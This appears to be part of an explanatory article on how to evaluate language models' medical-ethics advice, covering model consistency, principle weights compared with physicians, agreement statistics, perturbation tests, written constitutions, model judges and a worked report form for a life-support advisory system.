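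The researchers also put each case to twelve language models, ten times per model. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Models were generally no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005. Even when the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the answers recommended one option. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. A doctor can therefore ask a model the same question ten times to learn how consistent its answer is, but not whether other doctors would dispute it.

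### Inferring values from choices

To estimate the weights, Chandak and colleagues tagged each option as promoting a principle (+1), violating it (−1) or doing neither (0). They subtracted one option's tags from the other's and fitted the same formula as in the kidney surveys, with a weight for each principle instead of each patient feature.

Suppose continuing the baby's treatment promotes autonomy and violates non-maleficence, while stopping does the reverse. The difference in tags is then 2 for autonomy and −2 for non-maleficence. With invented weights of 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for non-maleficence, the weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the formula predicts that about 65% would continue.

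The researchers then converted each principle's weight, w, into a share, so that the four shares add up to 100%:

share of a principle = exp(w / 0.262) / the sum of exp(w / 0.262) over all four principles

This step magnifies small differences. Weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 become shares of about 43%, 29%, 14% and 14%, close to the physicians' combined result below. A 43.7% share for autonomy therefore does not mean that autonomy made up nearly half of each decision.

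| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians combined | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the twelve models fell within the range around the physicians' combined profile that included 95% of individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, while the lowest share for any physician was 17%. A model inside the physicians' range can still cause trouble because it resembles one opinionated doctor, and a hospital that relied on it would give every patient that doctor's view.

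People can also dispute the tags. Eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and each pair agreed on 59% of the tags on average. They disagreed mostly about whether an option involved a principle at all. When the researchers recalculated the weights with the revised tags, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, and the full ranking for only two. Yet the revised tags differed from the originals in just 38 of 400 places, because the researchers kept the original tag whenever the physicians had no majority.

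The models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed much less, with Gemini 3 Pro still among the closest and GPT-5.2 still among the furthest. VALUEPRISM is therefore better evidence of which models choose more like these physicians than of which principle a model puts first.

The results also apply only to the model versions tested. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, and autonomy's share had roughly doubled to 12%.

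### Comparing a system with people

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Mayo Clinic, used the majority answer of five physicians as the answer key for 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. The physicians agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77), and three language models agreed with one another almost as well (0.73). But the models matched the physicians' majority in only 22 to 27 of the 44 cases, with kappas of 0 to 0.32. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people.

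The team then revised the instructions and questions until it could not remove any more mismatches. After these revisions, the models matched the majority in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.82. However, the team had tuned the wording on the same cases it used for scoring, so these are training results. The improvement might have been much smaller on new cases.

One revision shows how much help the models received from the new wording. In this case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-emergency surgery. The original question was whether the surgeon could proceed, and Gemini answered yes, on the grounds that surgery was in the girl's best interest. The revised question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no. The new wording points to the ethical problem, which a doctor asking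 for advice might not have noticed.

The best model's kappa of 0.82 does not show that it did better than the physicians, whose kappa was 0.77, because the model was compared with a majority and the physicians with one another, and agreement between individuals is usually lower. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by using a leave-one-out reference, which checks each physician's ratings against those of the others. With this method, the best model's kappa was 0.694, against 0.709 for the physicians.

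The people in such a comparison should not be the ones who labelled the training data, because the system may have learned their habits. Raters from another hospital would be better, and they should answer each case before seeing the system's advice, since a plausible recommendation could sway them. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) describes language models' preferences in rare-disease cases but acknowledges that those preferences alone cannot show whether a model follows sound clinical ethics. Its authors have begun working with hospital ethics committees on a comparison with human decisions.

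Raters could instead grade finished advice, which is quicker but rewards good writing. In CardioBench's questions about talking to patients, the models scored 53 points higher out of 100 for overall quality than for covering what physicians had listed as necessary. Each answer also needs more than one grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a model's answer met a given standard.

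### Comparing models with one another

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* compared five models with one another, using no human answers. Each model answered 60 short cases three times. Pairs of models agreed 79.0% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.55. A hospital that switched from one of these models to another could therefore expect the opposite advice in about one case in five.

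All five models agreed in 32 of the 59 cases that all of them answered. In another 19, one model differed from the other four, and in 13 of those the exception was Llama-3-8B, by far the smallest model. It answered "yes" to the proposed action only 16.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% to 44.4% for the others. Llama-3-8B also gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, but a program that always answered "no" would do the same, so consistency is worth reporting but is weak evidence of quality.

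The models also produced confidence scores for their answers, with medians from 0.75 to 0.95. For diagnoses, a tester could check whether answers given with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time, but this check is impossible for ethical questions that have no answer key.

### Changing the wording and the facts

May and researchers from Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. According to UAB Reporter, they propose telling the two apart by taking a new scenario and varying both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference.

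VALUEPRISM includes a test of this kind. The researchers reworded the value-laden sentences in each case, replacing between 20% and 100% of the words, and gave the new versions to three models. The models departed from their usual recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% for unchanged cases. When the researchers reversed the meaning of these sentences, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, the rate rose to 23%.

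The models were therefore responding to more than surface wording. It is harder to say whether 23% is enough, because one reversed preference need not settle a case with several competing considerations, and nobody knows how many recommendations should have changed. A tester can avoid this problem by building pairs from easy cases. If two versions of a case differ only in whether a patient who refuses surgery has the capacity to decide, the advice should respect her refusal in the version where she has capacity. A few dozen such pairs could have exposed METHAD's error over competent refusals.

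Testers also need to check whether a system's answers change with the format of the question. May and his co-authors cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short written reply. A hospital whose doctors type questions in their own words therefore learns little from a multiple-choice score.

A tester can also leave out a fact that a good system should ask for, such as the woman's chance of waking. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for relying on ready-made scenarios and not checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. VALUEPRISM cannot test this, because its cases supply the facts and make it difficult to postpone the decision.

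### The same verdict for different reasons

A system can agree with people for reasons they would reject. People who reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree once the facts change, as in the example of the kidney patients who drank heavily.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 500 everyday moral questions, none chosen for medicine. Three people and seven language models answered each question and gave their reasons. The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions. Machidon and colleagues treat that majority as a point of comparison, not as the moral truth.

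In one question, someone asked to pay at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people rejected the excuse, two of them as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the questions about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of their answers), while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

People did not agree closely about reasons either. On the questions about excuses, two people chose the same main reason 63% of the time, and a person and a model did so 54% of the time. That gap is modest, but the models tended to err in the same direction. In the 60-case audit, reviewers compared the models' reasons in seven of the cases where all five models had answered "no", and found materially different justifications in two of them.

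A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Testers can check by changing the fact given as the reason. If a system recommends stopping the ventilator because of the woman's distress, they can add a note to her file that medication has relieved it. If the recommendation and its strength stay the same, the distress probably had less influence than the explanation suggested.

### Written principles in place of case labels

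A hospital could write down its principles and include them in a language model's instructions instead of collecting labelled cases. Developers call this text a constitution. Doctors and families can read it, and the hospital can revise it without retraining the model.

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with no such text and with three alternatives: the American Medical Association's principles (AMA), World Health Organization guidance on AI for health (WHO), and a short instruction to "first, do no harm". The models answered 400 clinical dilemmas that Claude drafted and people filtered. Each answer received 0, 1 or 2 points on each of twelve criteria, three for each of the four principles.

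| Text given to the models | Average score of the ten models | Score of the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| AMA principles | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| WHO guidance | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.65 | 1.45 |

The WHO text gave the best result for eight of the ten models but lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. Scores for autonomy and justice changed the most, while scores for beneficence were already close to the maximum. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing a text separately for each model. They found that a trial on 30 cases led to the same choice as all 400 about 90% of the time.

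The scores measure what an answer discusses. An answer earns points for respecting patients' preferences or considering vulnerable groups, whichever course it recommends. Two answers could both receive full marks even if one advised continuing the woman's ventilation and the other advised stopping it. The WHO text stresses autonomy and fair access, which the criteria reward, so part of the improvement may come from models repeating themes from their instructions. The results do not show whether the texts changed the models' recommendations.

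The ten language models also served as judges, with each answer scored by the nine that had not written it. On 100 items, their combined scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human annotators, close to the 0.79 between the annotators. The correlation for a single model judge was only 0.59. This supports using a panel of models to apply these criteria, but not to decide whether the criteria are right.

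Model judges can also be less reliable on some tasks than on others. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as graders of clinical answers on five tasks. On three of them, the best model for each task agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another. On patient-management cases, the best model reached 84% agreement with physicians, compared with 95% between physicians.

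Written guidance leaves open many questions that a labeller would have to settle. If it lists principles without ranking them, as Beauchamp and Childress do, how the model weighs them depends on its training. To find out how it weighs them, the hospital has to try the guidance on cases and have people judge the results. Those judgements are case labels, so the hospital needs labels for testing even if it used none to build the system.

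### Overrides and appeals

Once a system is in use, doctors will sometimes reject its advice, and families will sometimes challenge decisions based on it. The hospital should record what the system recommended, what the doctor did and why, and whether an ethics committee or a court later took a different view.

Doctors' reasons for overriding recommendations are more useful than the number of overrides. If doctors override 30 of 200 recommendations, and in 18 of those cases the form had no field for an important fact, the developer should change the form. If the other 12 overrides stem from disagreement about how much a small chance of recovery is worth, the labels and the doctors reflect different values, and retraining the system to agree with the doctors would only change whose values it follows.

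A low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that busy doctors accept it without thinking. Researchers have documented such uncritical acceptance, called automation bias, in other clinical decision support systems. The hospital should also review a random sample of the recommendations that doctors followed. Appeals are an incomplete record too because, like court cases, they leave out families who gave in. A committee that hears an appeal should reach its own view before seeing the system's output.

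### A worked report form

The form below describes an invented system that advises on continuing life support, and puts the system's score next to the information needed to interpret it. The ceiling is the highest share of individual raters' answers that any system could match if it gave one answer per case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1, tested in March 2026 |
| Target | What members of clinical ethics committees would advise |
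| Source | All 150 consultations about life support at four hospitals in 2025, with files as they stood before the committee met |
| Labellers | Five committee members from other hospitals, who had not labelled the training cases and answered separately without seeing the system's advice |
| Agreement between them | 71% between pairs; kappa 0.41 |
| Ceiling | 83% of individual answers |
| Score | 74% of individual answers; the majority answer in 96 of 120 cases (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 87%) |
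| Score for always answering "continue" | 55% of individual answers |
| Excluded cases | 30 of 150: the file gave no prognosis in 12, and the question had more than two reasonable options in 18 |
| Changed wording | Different advice in 3 of 40 reworded cases and 1 of 40 unchanged cases |
| Changed facts | Expected change of advice in 18 of 20 pairs that differed only in the patient's capacity |
| Review of reasons | Two reviewers read 40 explanations; 6 relied on a fact that was not in the file |
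| Overrides and appeals | None yet; the hospitals will review the record after six months |

An advertisement for this system would probably use the 80% figure, which would fall to 64% if the 30 excluded cases counted as failures. The case of the woman on the ventilator might have been excluded, since "another week, then reassess" is a third reasonable option.

The score also depends on how divided the raters were:

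| Raters' votes | Cases | System gave the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 48 | 45 (94%) |
| 4 to 1 | 42 | 33 (79%) |
| 3 to 2 | 30 | 18 (60%) |

In the closest cases, the system predicted the majority little better than chance, but a different panel might have had a different majority. The three unanimous cases it missed are more worrying, because in each one five people working separately all gave the other answer. The hospital should read those three files before it lets the system advise anyone.
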